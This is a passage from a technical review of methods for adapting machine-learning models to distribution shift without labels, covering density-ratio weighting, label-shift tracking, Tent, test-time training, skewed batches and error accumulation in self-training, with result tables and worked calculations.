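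The table gives the classification error in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs, for two of the four patterns. Each round has five inputs. The column for the current batch shows the best of four ratio estimators, chosen in hindsight. Diabetes and Breast are small tabular datasets. MNIST–SVHN mixes handwritten digits with digits photographed in natural scenes, and CIFAR–CINIC mixes object photographs from two collections.

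| Dataset and drift | Frozen | Current batch only | Entire history | ACCOUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, linear | 39.55 ± 6.58 | 37.85 ± 6.15 | 37.40 ± 6.56 | 35.92 ± 6.44 |
| Diabetes, square wave | 37.85 ± 6.67 | 37.00 ± 6.80 | 39.17 ± 6.67 | 36.45 ± 5.36 |
| Breast, linear | 10.25 ± 3.00 | 6.90 ± 0.77 | 3.59 ± 0.25 | 4.60 ± 0.16 |
| Breast, square wave | 9.92 ± 0.23 | 6.52 ± 0.91 | 4.67 ± 0.23 | 3.68 ± 0.58 |
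| MNIST–SVHN, linear | 8.19 ± 1.39 | 6.24 ± 1.52 | 6.65 ± 0.93 | 5.93 ± 0.72 |
| MNIST–SVHN, square wave | 11.28 ± 1.22 | 10.21 ± 0.53 | 13.68 ± 0.59 | 9.54 ± 0.40 |
| CIFAR–CINIC, linear | 29.24 ± 0.51 | 29.18 ± 1.50 | 28.17 ± 1.24 | 27.80 ± 0.83 |
| CIFAR–CINIC, square wave | 34.75 ± 0.29 | 33.56 ± 1.59 | 32.61 ± 0.69 | 31.08 ± 0.60 |

ACCOUS has the lowest mean error in seven of the eight rows, but some of its leads are small. On Diabetes with linear drift, its error is 3.6 points lower than the frozen model's, while results vary by more than 6 points between runs. Unless the two methods' errors rose and fell together across runs, the difference could be due to chance. The gains on Breast are much clearer.

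Breast with linear drift is the exception. Using the entire history was about one point better there, and the spreads are small. The window calculation does not explain this. V_T is at most 2 for a single move from one distribution to the other, so the drift is at most 0.0002 per round. With five inputs per round, the best window would be about 108 rounds at that speed and only about 270 rounds at a quarter of it, which is still a small part of the stream. A rough estimate of the ratio may be good enough for this dataset, in which case the noise from the short-interval learners would add more error than the outdated inputs do.

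On synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues also tested a single input per round. The positive class lies outside the negative class on both sides of the origin, so no single linear classifier suits both distributions. All four ratio estimators that used only the current input did worse than the frozen model under every pattern of drift. Under the square wave, their errors were 35.1–36.4%, against 33.2 ± 0.6% for the frozen model. Using the entire history was also worse than the frozen model, at 34.8 ± 0.3%, while ACCOUS reached 29.3 ± 0.8%.

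When the drift was linear, using the entire history worked as well as ACCOUS, with an error of 27.1 ± 0.7% against 27.7 ± 0.5%. Reducing the inputs per round from five to one raised ACCOUS's error by less than one percentage point under all four patterns.

Under the square wave, the largest weight went to the base learner whose interval length matched the time between switches, which suggests that the algorithm works as intended.

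Unlike the algorithm in the theorem, the implementation caps the weights at 100, ignores base learners with intervals of one or two rounds, and, for images, retrains only the last layer of the network. A mixture of two distributions generally violates the assumption about the form of the ratio, so the good results suggest that the method tolerates some error in its model of the ratio.

In these experiments, covariate shift holds at least approximately by construction. A test on US high-school yearbook photographs is closer to real use. The task is to predict a student's gender. Photographs from before 1945 serve as source data, and later ones arrive in chronological order, ten per round. Using the entire history worked well at first but produced large errors after about 400 rounds, while ACCOUS had the lowest average error of the methods tested. The theorem's assumptions are less clearly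 met here, because some later hairstyles may be absent from the source data or may have become common among the other gender.

### When only the class frequencies change

Tracking is easier under label shift, because the unknown is a list of K class frequencies instead of a function of the whole input. Each batch also provides an unbiased estimate of these frequencies through the model's confusion matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the probability that the model predicts class i when the true class is j. If qₜ is the vector of current class frequencies, the expected frequencies of the model's predictions are Cqₜ, so multiplying the observed prediction frequencies by C⁻¹ gives qₜ on average.

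Suppose a wildlife model recognises 90% of foxes but also labels 20% of badgers as foxes. If it labels 62% of the animals as foxes, the estimated share of foxes is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 60%. A single image gives an impossible estimate: 114% if the model predicts "fox" and −29% if it predicts "badger". The average of these estimates over many images is still 60%.

The density ratio under covariate shift generally has no unbiased estimate. Zhang and colleagues point out that the observed loss for the ratio is unbiased, but the ratio that minimises this loss is not. They therefore estimate the ratio separately before training the predictor.

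Bai and colleagues use the estimated frequencies to weight the model's average loss on each class in the source data. A negative estimate can make this weighted loss non-convex. They prove that gradient descent still works, because the expected loss is convex. For a step size η, the dynamic regret is at most of the order of

ηT + 1/η + √(V_T T/η),

where V_T is now the sum of the absolute changes in the class frequencies. A larger step follows changes faster but adds more noise, so choosing η is much like choosing a window. The best choice depends on V_T, which is again unknown. Bai and colleagues therefore run several differently configured learners and combine them, which gives a regret of the order of V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3). Divided by T, this is the same (V_T/T)^(1/3) as for covariate shift.

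Another version is for changes that are gradual or follow a pattern, such as the seasons. It uses past data as a hint about the next update, and its regret is of order (V_T G_T T)^(1/3). G_T is small when past data predict the next round well, and it is at most of order T, so a useless hint does not worsen the rate.

*Online Label Shift* (2023) leaves the classifier unchanged and multiplies its predicted probability for each class by that class's estimated current frequency divided by its source frequency. This works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, including a random forest. After deployment it requires only the classifier, its confusion matrix and the source class frequencies, whereas ACCOUS needs the full source dataset. To track the frequencies, it averages the single-batch estimates over intervals in which they change little, again without knowing V_T. The expected regret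 is at most of the order of

K^(1/6) T^(2/3) V_T^(1/3) / σ^(2/3) + √(KT) / σ,

up to logarithmic factors, where σ is the smallest singular value of C and measures how well the predictions distinguish the classes. In the wildlife example, the noise in a single estimate of the fox share is about 0.69. For a weaker model that labels 60% of foxes and 50% of badgers as foxes, it is about 5. If the noise in the window calculation is c/√w instead of 1/√w, the lowest error is proportional to c^(2/3), which corresponds to the factor σ^(−2/3) in the theorem.

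Unlike the result for covariate shift, this one has a matching lower bound for the same problem. No algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of max(T^(2/3) V_T^(1/3), √T). The paper also studies streams whose labels arrive after each prediction, where the regret depends on T and V_T in the same way. But according to the paper, the two regrets are not directly comparable, because they are measured against different competitors. With labels, the competitor is the best model in a class for each round, while without labels it is the original classifier, corrected with the true class frequencies. Without labels, an algorithm that starts from a poor classifier can therefore have low regret and still make many errors.

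The theorem treats the confusion matrix as known. Estimating it from N₀ labelled examples adds an error of order 1/√N₀ per round. The paper assumes that T is at most of order √N₀, which keeps the accumulated error bounded by a constant. This assumption is stricter than necessary, because the accumulated error T/√N₀ stays below the √T term as long as N₀ is at least T.

The experiments use streams of 1,000 rounds, with ten inputs per round. On CIFAR-10 images with randomly flipping class frequencies, the uncorrected classifier had an error of 16%, compared with 11% when averaging the entire history, 10% with the new method, and 5.4% when the true frequencies were known. When the frequencies followed a sine wave, the new method and the average over the entire history both had an error of 11%. The benefit depends on the pattern because the new method improved the frequency estimates more under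 random flips, where it lowered their mean squared error from 0.27 to 0.17, than under the sine wave, where it lowered the error from 0.14 to 0.13.

Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, also estimate class frequencies from a stream, starting from a prior distribution whose parameters they adjust as inputs arrive. They find a trade-off between how quickly the estimate converges and how accurate it becomes. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the streaming version reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between estimated and true frequencies by up to 12% relative to earlier methods. A batch version, which uses all the inputs together, reduced it by up to 40%.

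These methods correct a classifier's outputs or retrain its last layer, but they do not change the features it uses. Wu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, also update the features through self-supervised learning, which trains a network on tasks constructed from the inputs alone. They show that methods relying on an estimated gradient of the loss, such as gradient descent in Bai and colleagues, must adjust the classifier before updating the features. If the features have already adapted to the current batch, the model and the estimated class frequencies both depend on the same random inputs, and the gradient estimate may become biased.

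A feature update also needs more inputs than one round provides. In one test, a step of the method from *Online Label Shift* took 0.069 seconds without a feature update and 17.1 seconds with one. Wu and colleagues therefore collect the inputs of 100 rounds before each update, which cuts the additional time by 99% but leaves the features up to 100 rounds out of date.

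## Updating a model from its own predictions

ACCOUS retrains its predictor on the labelled source data in every round, which many operators cannot do. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) points out that a developer may distribute a model without its source data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and that reprocessing the data during use may take too much computation. ImageNet, for example, a standard training set for image classifiers, has 1.2 million labelled images. Even an operator who has the data may gain little from this retraining, because density-ratio weights can lose their effect in a large network.

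The operator can still use the trained network and the current batch to compute the batch's normalisation statistics, the network's predictions, and its error on a side task whose answers come from the input itself. An update can use any of these, but none of them contains the correct labels. As with Worlds A and B, an update therefore lowers the prediction error only if some assumption about the stream is true.

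### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

A batch-normalisation layer turns each internal signal h into

γ (h − μ) / σ + β,

where μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. The simplest update, as in the earlier example of foggy images, replaces μ and σ with the values for the current batch and leaves everything else alone. It needs no loss function and no gradient.

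Using new statistics greatly reduces error on corrupted images. CIFAR-10-C consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. At the highest level, Wang and colleagues measured an error rate of 40.8% with the frozen network and 17.3% with new statistics.

### Tent

The entropy of a prediction measures how uncertain it is:

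H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Tent, short for "test entropy", uses the average entropy over a batch as its proxy loss. The online version works as follows.

1. Before the stream starts, discard the stored μ and σ, and fix all parameters except γ and β.
2. For each batch, compute μ and σ layer by layer and predict the labels.
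3. Compute the mean entropy of these predictions and its gradient with respect to γ and β.
4. Move γ and β a small step against the gradient. The new values take effect from the next batch.

Tent changes less than 1% of the network's parameters. This restriction matters because updating all the parameters never improved on the frozen model in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Tent also needs batches, because with a single input the network can reduce the entropy to zero by assigning all the probability to the class it already predicts.

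The table shows classification errors in per cent. In these tests, Tent adapted to the test inputs before making its final predictions. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Test | Frozen | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, highest severity | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C, highest severity | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 |
| Trained on SVHN, tested on MNIST | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
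| Trained on MNIST, tested on SVHN | 71.3 | not reported | 79.8 |

On CIFAR-10-C, Tent reduces the error by 26.5 points, of which 23.5 come from the new statistics. The entropy step contributes more on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, where online Tent reached an average error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new statistics alone.

Lower entropy does not reliably mean fewer errors. Across CIFAR-100-C, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in the true loss was only 0.22. Tent also brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets built by repeating the collection procedures of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Frozen models make more errors on these sets than on the original test sets, so there is a shift that Tent cannot correct.

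### How minimising entropy moves the boundary

A logistic model with two classes shows what the entropy step does. Let z be the model's score for an input and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the predicted probability of class 1, so the model predicts class 1 when z is positive. The entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Therefore

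dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p).

A step against this gradient moves every score away from zero. The effect is strongest at scores of about ±1.54, where confidence is 82%, and fades as confidence approaches 100%.

The inputs' scores cannot change independently, because they depend on the same parameters. Suppose the only adjustable parameter is a bias added to every score, and a batch has nine inputs with a score of +1 and one with a score of −1. At both scores, p(1 − p) is 0.197. With a step size of 1, the bias rises by (9 − 1) × 0.197 / 10, or about 0.157, and the negative score becomes −0.843. Repeating the step on the same batch makes that score positive at the sixth step, and from then on all ten inputs raise the bias.

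This calculation does not use the correct labels. If class 1 is "fox" and the model had classified the lone input as a badger, the update corrects an error when the input is a fox but creates one when it is a badger.

With five inputs at +1 and five at −1, the pushes cancel and the bias doesn't change. This balance is unstable, because if the bias rises slightly, the positive scores move towards the point of strongest push and the negative scores move away from it, so the bias rises further. At scores beyond ±1.54, the pushes instead return the bias to where it was. A wide gap between the two groups can even keep a minority's scores from changing sign. With nine inputs at +5 and one at −5, the bias settles at about 1.4, and the lone input's score is about −3.6.

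Minimising entropy is therefore most likely to help when few inputs lie near the boundary between classes, each batch contains the classes in balanced proportions, and most of the initial predictions are correct. The move from MNIST to SVHN violates the last condition, since the frozen model misclassified 71.3% of the inputs, and Tent increased the error.

### What theory says about pseudo-labels

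A model can also be trained further on its own predictions, as if they were correct labels. Wang and colleagues compared Tent with a version of this method that uses only predictions above a confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10-C, this version had an error of 15.7%, lower than with new normalization statistics alone but higher than with Tent.

*Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-Labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Wibisono, 2022) analyses a linear classifier updated from its own predictions. The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and the inputs of each are normally distributed around yμ with variance σ² in every direction. The classifier predicts the sign of wᵀx, starts out better than chance and receives unlimited unlabelled inputs. Its error depends only on the angle between w and μ and is lowest when they point the same way.

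A hard pseudo-label is the predicted class, here the sign of wᵀx. A conjugate pseudo-label, which Goyal et al. proposed in 2022, is a graded value derived from the loss function. For squared loss it is the score wᵀx. For logistic loss it is tanh(wᵀx), and the resulting training loss equals the prediction's entropy plus a constant, so Tent's objective is a special case.

With squared loss and conjugate labels, each gradient step of size η multiplies the ratio of w's component along μ to its perpendicular component by

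1 + η‖μ‖² / (1 + ησ²).

If μ has length 2, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, this factor is about 1.36. A classifier that starts 60 degrees away from μ has an error rate of 15.9%. Five steps reduce it to 3.0%, close to the minimum of 2.3%.

Training on hard pseudo-labels with squared loss does not bring w to the direction of μ. In the proof, the scores approach +1 and −1, where they equal the pseudo-labels, so learning stops with w still at an angle to μ. The proof assumes noiseless inputs, which all lie exactly at μ or −μ. Any classifier that starts better than chance already labels these inputs correctly, so the failure affects the direction of w but not its accuracy. For logistic and exponential losses, Wang and Wibisono show that both kinds of label lead to the right direction, again without noise. The guaranteed growth of the ratio is only logarithmic in the number of steps.

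We can learn little about skewed batches from these results, because the classifier has no bias term and an input x produces the same update as −x. The class frequencies therefore have no effect on the average update, even if 99% of the inputs belong to one class, so the drift in the example with ten inputs cannot occur here.

The assumption of equal noise in all directions matters more. With squared loss and conjugate labels, the update turns w towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. In the numerical example, the mean squared input along μ is 2² + 1 = 5. Brightness might also vary, in a perpendicular direction, with a variance of 9. Unless w started with no component in that direction, it would then eventually turn towards brightness, and the error would rise to 50%.

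Wang and Wibisono also describe a result by Kumar et al. (2020) for a moving distribution. Training on hard pseudo-labels can produce a good classifier for a distribution far from the source if the inputs shift there in small steps through intermediate distributions. This result also assumes unlimited unlabelled data.

### A side task with known answers

Test-time training avoids using the model's class predictions as labels. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to recognise the angle, which is known because the algorithm chose it.

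The network has shared early layers followed by two branches, one that predicts the class and one that predicts the rotation angle. Before deployment, the developer trains both branches together on the source data. When a new image arrives, the algorithm makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of it and takes ten gradient steps to better predict their rotation. These steps change the shared layers, which the class branch then uses to make its prediction. Afterward, the algorithm restores the original parameters. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the updated parameters for the next image.

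On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, online test-time training had a lower error than a domain adaptation method for 13 of the 15 kinds of corruption, although that method had all the unlabelled test images from the start. Sun and colleagues also tested a drift in which image noise slowly increased. Errors rose for every method, but more slowly for online test-time training than for the same network without updates.

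Test-time training also helped on CIFAR-10.1, where Tent did not. An ordinary network had an error rate of 17.4%. Adding the side task during training lowered it to 16.7%, and test-time updates lowered it further to 15.9%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from the change in training before deployment.

The side task must be relevant to the main one. On a set of video frames, updates on single images raised accuracy for dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%, but accuracy for aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%. Most of the aeroplane images that Sun and colleagues inspected had black margins that revealed how the image had been rotated, and an aeroplane in the sky often has no obvious upright position. In their analysis, an update helps when the gradients of the side task's loss and the main task's true loss point in similar directions, but computing the second gradient requires labels.

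Unlike Tent, the method requires the developer to plan for adaptation when training the model. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, note that this takes extra computation and that the side task must be designed carefully so that the model doesn't overfit to it. Later versions replace rotation with other tasks, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image.

### Batches with an unusual mix of classes

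Wang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both shuffled their test images, so each part of the stream had roughly the same mix of classes as the whole. Images from a wildlife camera arrive in the order they were taken, so a family of foxes that stays in front of it for an hour can fill whole batches.

Recomputing the statistics also does harm in such batches, but in the opposite direction to the entropy step. In the batch with nine scores of +1 and one of −1, the mean is 0.8. Subtracting it moves the nine to +0.2 and the lone score to −1.8. This leaves the common class close to the boundary, where a little noise can cause a wrong prediction. In a batch with only one class, recentring removes the class signal, as in the earlier snow example.

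*Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang and Chung, 2024) analyses this effect for four classes centred on the corners of a rectangle and equally frequent in training. If the rectangle is two standard deviations wide and four high, the best classifier labels 82% of each class correctly. If one class then rises to 45% of the inputs and the opposite one falls to 5%, while the distribution within each class stays the same, recentring lowers accuracy to 64% on the common class and raises it to 92% on the rare one. Overall accuracy falls to 72%, whereas the frozen classifier would have stayed at 82%.

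Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the damage on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-18 network. They drew batches of up to 500 images from a limited number of classes and adapted the network to each batch separately. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Only the last row uses corrupted images.

| Classes in the batch | Frozen | New statistics | Tent | LAME | Channel-selective |
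|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 69.5 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 79.1 | 62.3 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 10.0 | 66.9 |
| 500 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 14.5 | 69.5 |
| 500, corruption level 3 of 5 | 33.1 | 43.5 | 44.1 | 0.3 | 40.1 |

When each batch contains only one class, recomputing the normalisation statistics and running Tent each lose 70 points, even though the images within each class come from the same distribution as in training. Tent took ten entropy steps per batch here, but its results hardly differ from those of recomputing the statistics alone, so nearly all the damage comes from the normalisation step. The damage appears within a single batch, so it is separate from the errors that can build up over a long stream and end in collapse.

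When normalisation statistics are recomputed on a new batch, the batch needs to match the class frequencies of the training data, whether or not these are balanced. Vianna and colleagues trained a network to detect fatty liver in ultrasound images, 84% of which came from patients with the disease. On new images from the same source with the same proportions, recomputing the statistics changed accuracy from 82.3% to 83.1%. It reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 67.2% when half of the images came from healthy patients, and from 51.6% to 21.9% when all of them did.

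### Remedies for skewed batches

One remedy is to restore the balance before updating. NOTE (Gong et al., 2022) keeps a memory of past inputs, with similar numbers from each predicted class, and adapts to that memory instead of the latest batch. In the example with ten inputs, the pushes on the bias would cancel if the memory held equal numbers from each side. NOTE also uses a form of normalisation that accounts for each input individually.

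The memory can only balance the predicted classes, because the true ones are unknown. If a camera records only foxes and the model mistakes a tenth of them for badgers, these mistakes gradually come to fill half the memory. Jang and Chung likewise criticize such methods in general because their success depends on the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, which is lowest when the class frequencies have changed most.

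LAME (Boudiaf et al., 2022) leaves the network's parameters unchanged and adjusts only its output probabilities, so that similar inputs in a batch tend to receive the same label. This suits a batch of consecutive video frames. In the table, LAME avoided the failure on skewed batches but failed on mixed ones. Its accuracy was exactly 100% on batches with one class and 10% on batches with ten, which suggests that it gave every image in a batch the same label. Vianna and colleagues used the default settings from LAME's published code, and other settings might have prevented this.

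Vianna and colleagues propose updating only some of the statistics. Before deployment, their method uses the labelled source data to measure how much each channel's mean and standard deviation change when a batch contains a single class. Channels whose statistics change a lot keep their stored values. The share of channels kept this way rises from none in the first normalisation layer to all in the last, because later layers separate the classes more clearly and recentring does more harm there. The method then estimates the class frequencies from a first round of predictions and selects the channels again. In the table, it limits the loss on one-class batches to about 22 points, but its gain on corrupted images with many classes is smaller.

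Jang and Chung's method, DART, trains a small module to correct the prediction errors that normalisation causes. Before deployment, it applies the normalisation step to batches of source data with many different class mixes and trains the module on the resulting predictions. On a version of CIFAR-10-C in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, normalisation alone was less accurate than the frozen model. Adding DART raised the accuracy of normalisation by 18.1 points.

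Jang and Chung found that the average prediction alone does not reliably show whether a batch is skewed. As the imbalance grew, the average prediction first moved away from equal frequencies and then back towards them, because the network became unsure about nearly every input. DART therefore also measures how confident the predictions are.

Other methods change the entropy objective. Liang and colleagues describe EATA, which updates only on inputs whose entropy is below a threshold. This excludes the least certain predictions but does not address class imbalance. In the example with ten inputs, all the entropies are equal, so the filter would keep all the inputs or none.

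Another alternative is to maximise mutual information, which makes individual predictions confident while keeping the average prediction spread over the classes. In the same example, subtracting the entropy of the average prediction from Tent's objective reduces the first update to the bias from 0.157 to about 0.005. The extra term needs the right weight. Doubling it would lower the bias by about 0.15, moving the nine positive scores towards the boundary even if all nine were correct.

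### Larger vision models and language models

Many newer vision models use layer normalisation, which standardises the signals of each input separately. A fox is then normalised the same way in a batch of foxes as in a mixed batch, so recentring cannot remove the class signal as it did above. SAR, one of the methods Jang and Chung discuss, uses layer normalisation for this reason. The entropy step can still favour the majority, because the inputs share parameters. SAR also steers the network towards parameter values where small changes have little effect on the entropy, which makes it less sensitive to unreliable inputs.

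The range of adjustable parameters has also grown. In their 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues list prompts, the inputs themselves and low-rank adapters alongside normalisation layers and full networks. A low-rank adapter leaves a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Like Tent's scales and shifts, an adapter reduces the computing resources needed for updates and limits how the model can change, but it supplies no information about the labels.

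Unlike image classifiers, language models learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, and ordinary text contains the answer. An operator who only wants better next-word predictions therefore has labels for the whole stream and can test on later text whether an update helped.

Next-word prediction is a side task when a language model is used for another purpose, as predicting rotation is for an image classifier. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to suggest diagnoses and keeps training it on incoming notes that omit the final diagnosis. The model can learn new abbreviations and drug names, but the notes do not show whether its suggestions are correct, so better next-word prediction need not mean better diagnoses.

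A language model can also produce its own training targets. Niu and colleagues describe methods that generate several answers to the same question and use agreement among them as a training signal. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independently correct with probability 0.6, the majority of 11 attempts is correct about 75% of the time. If that probability is 0.4, the majority is correct only about 25% of the time. Training on the majority answer reinforces whichever answer the model was already more likely to give, much as the entropy step does. Checking answers with an outside tool, for example by running a program the model has written, can prevent this, but it relies on feedback that label-free adaptation does not have.

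## Errors over a long stream and the methods that contain them

When a model trains on its own predictions, its mistakes become part of its training data. Suppose a wildlife model misclassifies a few badgers in fog as foxes. Training on these predictions shifts its decision boundary so that it also labels similar badgers as foxes, and the next batch contains more wrong labels. One update may do little harm, but a deployed model can make thousands without anyone correcting it.

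The error after many steps depends on how it grows. An error that starts at 2% reaches about 77% after 20 steps if it grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, but 22% if each step adds one percentage point. Theorists have proved bounds with both multiplicative and additive growth for drifting streams.

### Self-training in small steps

A model that retrains on its own labels can keep up with a large shift if it adapts in small steps, even when the same shift would ruin it in one jump. Suppose a new sensor reads −1 for intact parts and +1 for faulty ones, half the parts are faulty, and a model puts its threshold at 0. Both readings rise by 0.5 per month. The sensor's age is part of the input, so this is covariate shift. After a month the readings are −0.5 and 1.5, and the old threshold still labels both correctly. Retraining on these labels with the widest possible margin moves the threshold to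 0.5, and repeating this every month keeps the error at zero. If the operator waits four months before retraining, the readings are 1 and 3. The old threshold then labels every part faulty, and retraining on those labels doesn't correct the mistake.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, turn this idea into a theorem. In each of T steps, the current model labels n new inputs, and a new model trains on those labels alone. The models are linear, with a score wᵀx + b whose sign gives the class. The length of w is at most 1/γ, where γ is the target margin between the boundary and the data. The loss of an input is 1 if its label is wrong. If its label is right, the loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the size of the score rises from 0 to 1, and is 0 for larger scores.

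The theorem assumes that the class frequencies stay fixed, that for each distribution some model has an average loss of at most α*, and that each class's distribution at one step can be turned into its distribution at the next without moving any input further than s. It doesn't require covariate shift, so the best model may change from step to step.

If s is smaller than γ, the argument takes two steps. Moving an input by s changes its score by at most s/γ. The old model can therefore mislabel the moved input only if the input's old loss was at least 1 − s/γ. If the old average loss was L, at most a share L/(1 − s/γ) of the new labels are wrong. Each wrong label can mislead the comparison between the new model and the best model twice, once for each of them, so the new loss is at most

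2L / (1 − s/γ) + α* + a sampling error of order 1/√n.

Repeating the argument gives a bound on the final loss of

βᵀ⁺¹ (α₀ + a sampling error of order √(log T / n)), with β = 2 / (1 − s/γ),

where α₀ is the initial loss. Since β is never below 2, the bound is useful only for short streams or very small initial losses. With α₀ = 2% and unlimited unlabelled data, it is at least 64% after four steps and exceeds 100% after five. If each step covers half the margin, as in the sensor example, β is 4 and the bound exceeds 100% after two steps. But when the initial loss is zero and the data are unlimited, the loss stays at zero for any number of steps.

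In the worst case, the loss does grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct streams on which it doubles every two steps until it reaches 50%, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. A loss that starts at 2% reaches 50% in at most 12 steps. Without any shift, repeated self-training can still raise the loss, but only linearly, to at most (T + 1)α₀, while a frozen model would keep its loss of α₀.

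Under stronger assumptions, errors do not accumulate, because an idealised form of self-training recovers the best classifier at every step. The assumptions are that each class is normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, the initial model is nearly optimal, the class means move slowly relative to their separation, and the unlabelled data are unlimited. The equal variance matters here, as it did in Wang and Wibisono's analysis.

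Kumar and colleagues also compared ways of using the same kind of intermediate data. The table gives each method's accuracy on the final distribution, in per cent. The first dataset is synthetic. The second has handwritten digits that rotate from 0–5 degrees to 55–60 degrees. The third has the yearbook photographs also used to test ACCOUS, here from 1905 to 1973.

| Method | Synthetic | Rotating digits | Yearbooks |
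|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the final distribution only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Self-training step by step | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The order of the data helps, since the pooled method used the same intermediate images without their order. Self-training also needs something to change the model, because the model's predictions already match the labels it generates. In the theorem, the margin does this. In a second run on the digits, removing dropout and batch normalisation during self-training cut accuracy from 83.8% to 45.8%, and replacing hard labels with probabilities cut it to 44.1%.

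Gradual change helps a method only if each step is small by the measure that method depends on. In another version of the digit stream, images at the final angle gradually replaced upright ones, five per cent at a time. Step-by-step self-training then reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as self-training on the final distribution alone. Self-training needs each input to stay close to earlier inputs of its class, and a slow change in proportions doesn't provide that. The ACCOUS guarantee instead uses total variation distance, which is small for this stream but large when every image is rotated by a few degrees, because almost all the inputs are then new.

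### From exponential to linear growth

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the exponential bound with a linear one. They assume that small changes in an input change the model's score only a little, and that small changes in the score or the label change the loss only a little. Let Δ be the average Wasserstein distance between successive distributions of inputs and labels. If ε₀ is the initial model's expected loss on the source distribution, the final loss is with high probability at most

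ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)),

where O hides constants and Õ also hides logarithmic factors. TΔ is the length of the path that the stream takes, and T/√n adds up the sampling errors of the individual steps.

This is much better than exponential growth, but it does not show that self-training beats the frozen model. The proof starts from a lemma that any model's loss differs between two distributions by at most an amount proportional to the distance between them. The same lemma bounds the frozen model's final loss by ε₀ + O(TΔ), without the sampling terms. So if the path is long enough for the frozen model to fail, the bound for self-training is too weak to guarantee success. The exponential bound is more informative in the sensor example, where it guarantees zero loss even though the frozen threshold fails.

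The linear bound is more useful for deciding how often to update. If a stream delivers N inputs over T updates, each update gets n = N/T of them, and the accumulated sampling error T/√n equals T^(3/2)/√N. Halving the number of updates divides this term by about 2.8, but each update then covers about twice the shift, which may exceed the margin and produce wrong labels. In experiments on four datasets, Wang, Li and Zhao found that the error first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased. Their bound predicts such an optimum mainly because of its constants and logarithmic factors. Without them, the bound is T/√n + 1/√(nT), which for fixed n is smallest at a T of about 0.6, less than one step.

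### Why early improvement can turn into collapse

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a small model in which entropy minimisation first helps and later does harm. The data have two features and two equally common, normally distributed classes. The shift rotates the data slightly and adds noise, mostly across the direction that separates the classes. The model has a normalisation layer and a linear classifier, and adaptation changes only the scale of each feature.

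With a noise variance of 4 in the noisiest direction, accuracy rises and stays high. With a variance of 25, it rises at first, but the model then moves past the good solution and towards the noisy direction. Spreading inputs out along that direction makes the predictions confident, and the entropy loss rewards only confidence. An operator who tested the model after a short trial would see only the improvement.

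The adapted parameters keep growing in this model, and Press and colleagues found the same growth in a real network. The growth there became visible only well after accuracy had fallen, so an alarm based on parameter size would have come too late.

### What the stabilisers restrict

Methods for long streams limit which predictions can update the model or how much the model can change. Both limits also slow useful changes.

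CoTTA (2022) keeps a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the adapting network's weights. The teacher labels several altered copies of each image, and the adapting network trains on the average of those labels. Averaging the weights dampens brief errors but delays the response to a real change in the data. For example, if the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, it lags by about 100 steps. CoTTA also resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their source values at every step, so a weight goes 1,000 steps between resets on average.

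EATA restricts both the inputs and the weights. Besides the entropy threshold, it has a second filter that skips inputs whose predicted probabilities resemble the average of earlier predictions. A long run of foxes then has less influence, but the model also has fewer inputs to learn from. For the weights, EATA adds a penalty

λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ⁰ is the source value of parameter i, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the predictions depend on it. Important parameters therefore move least.

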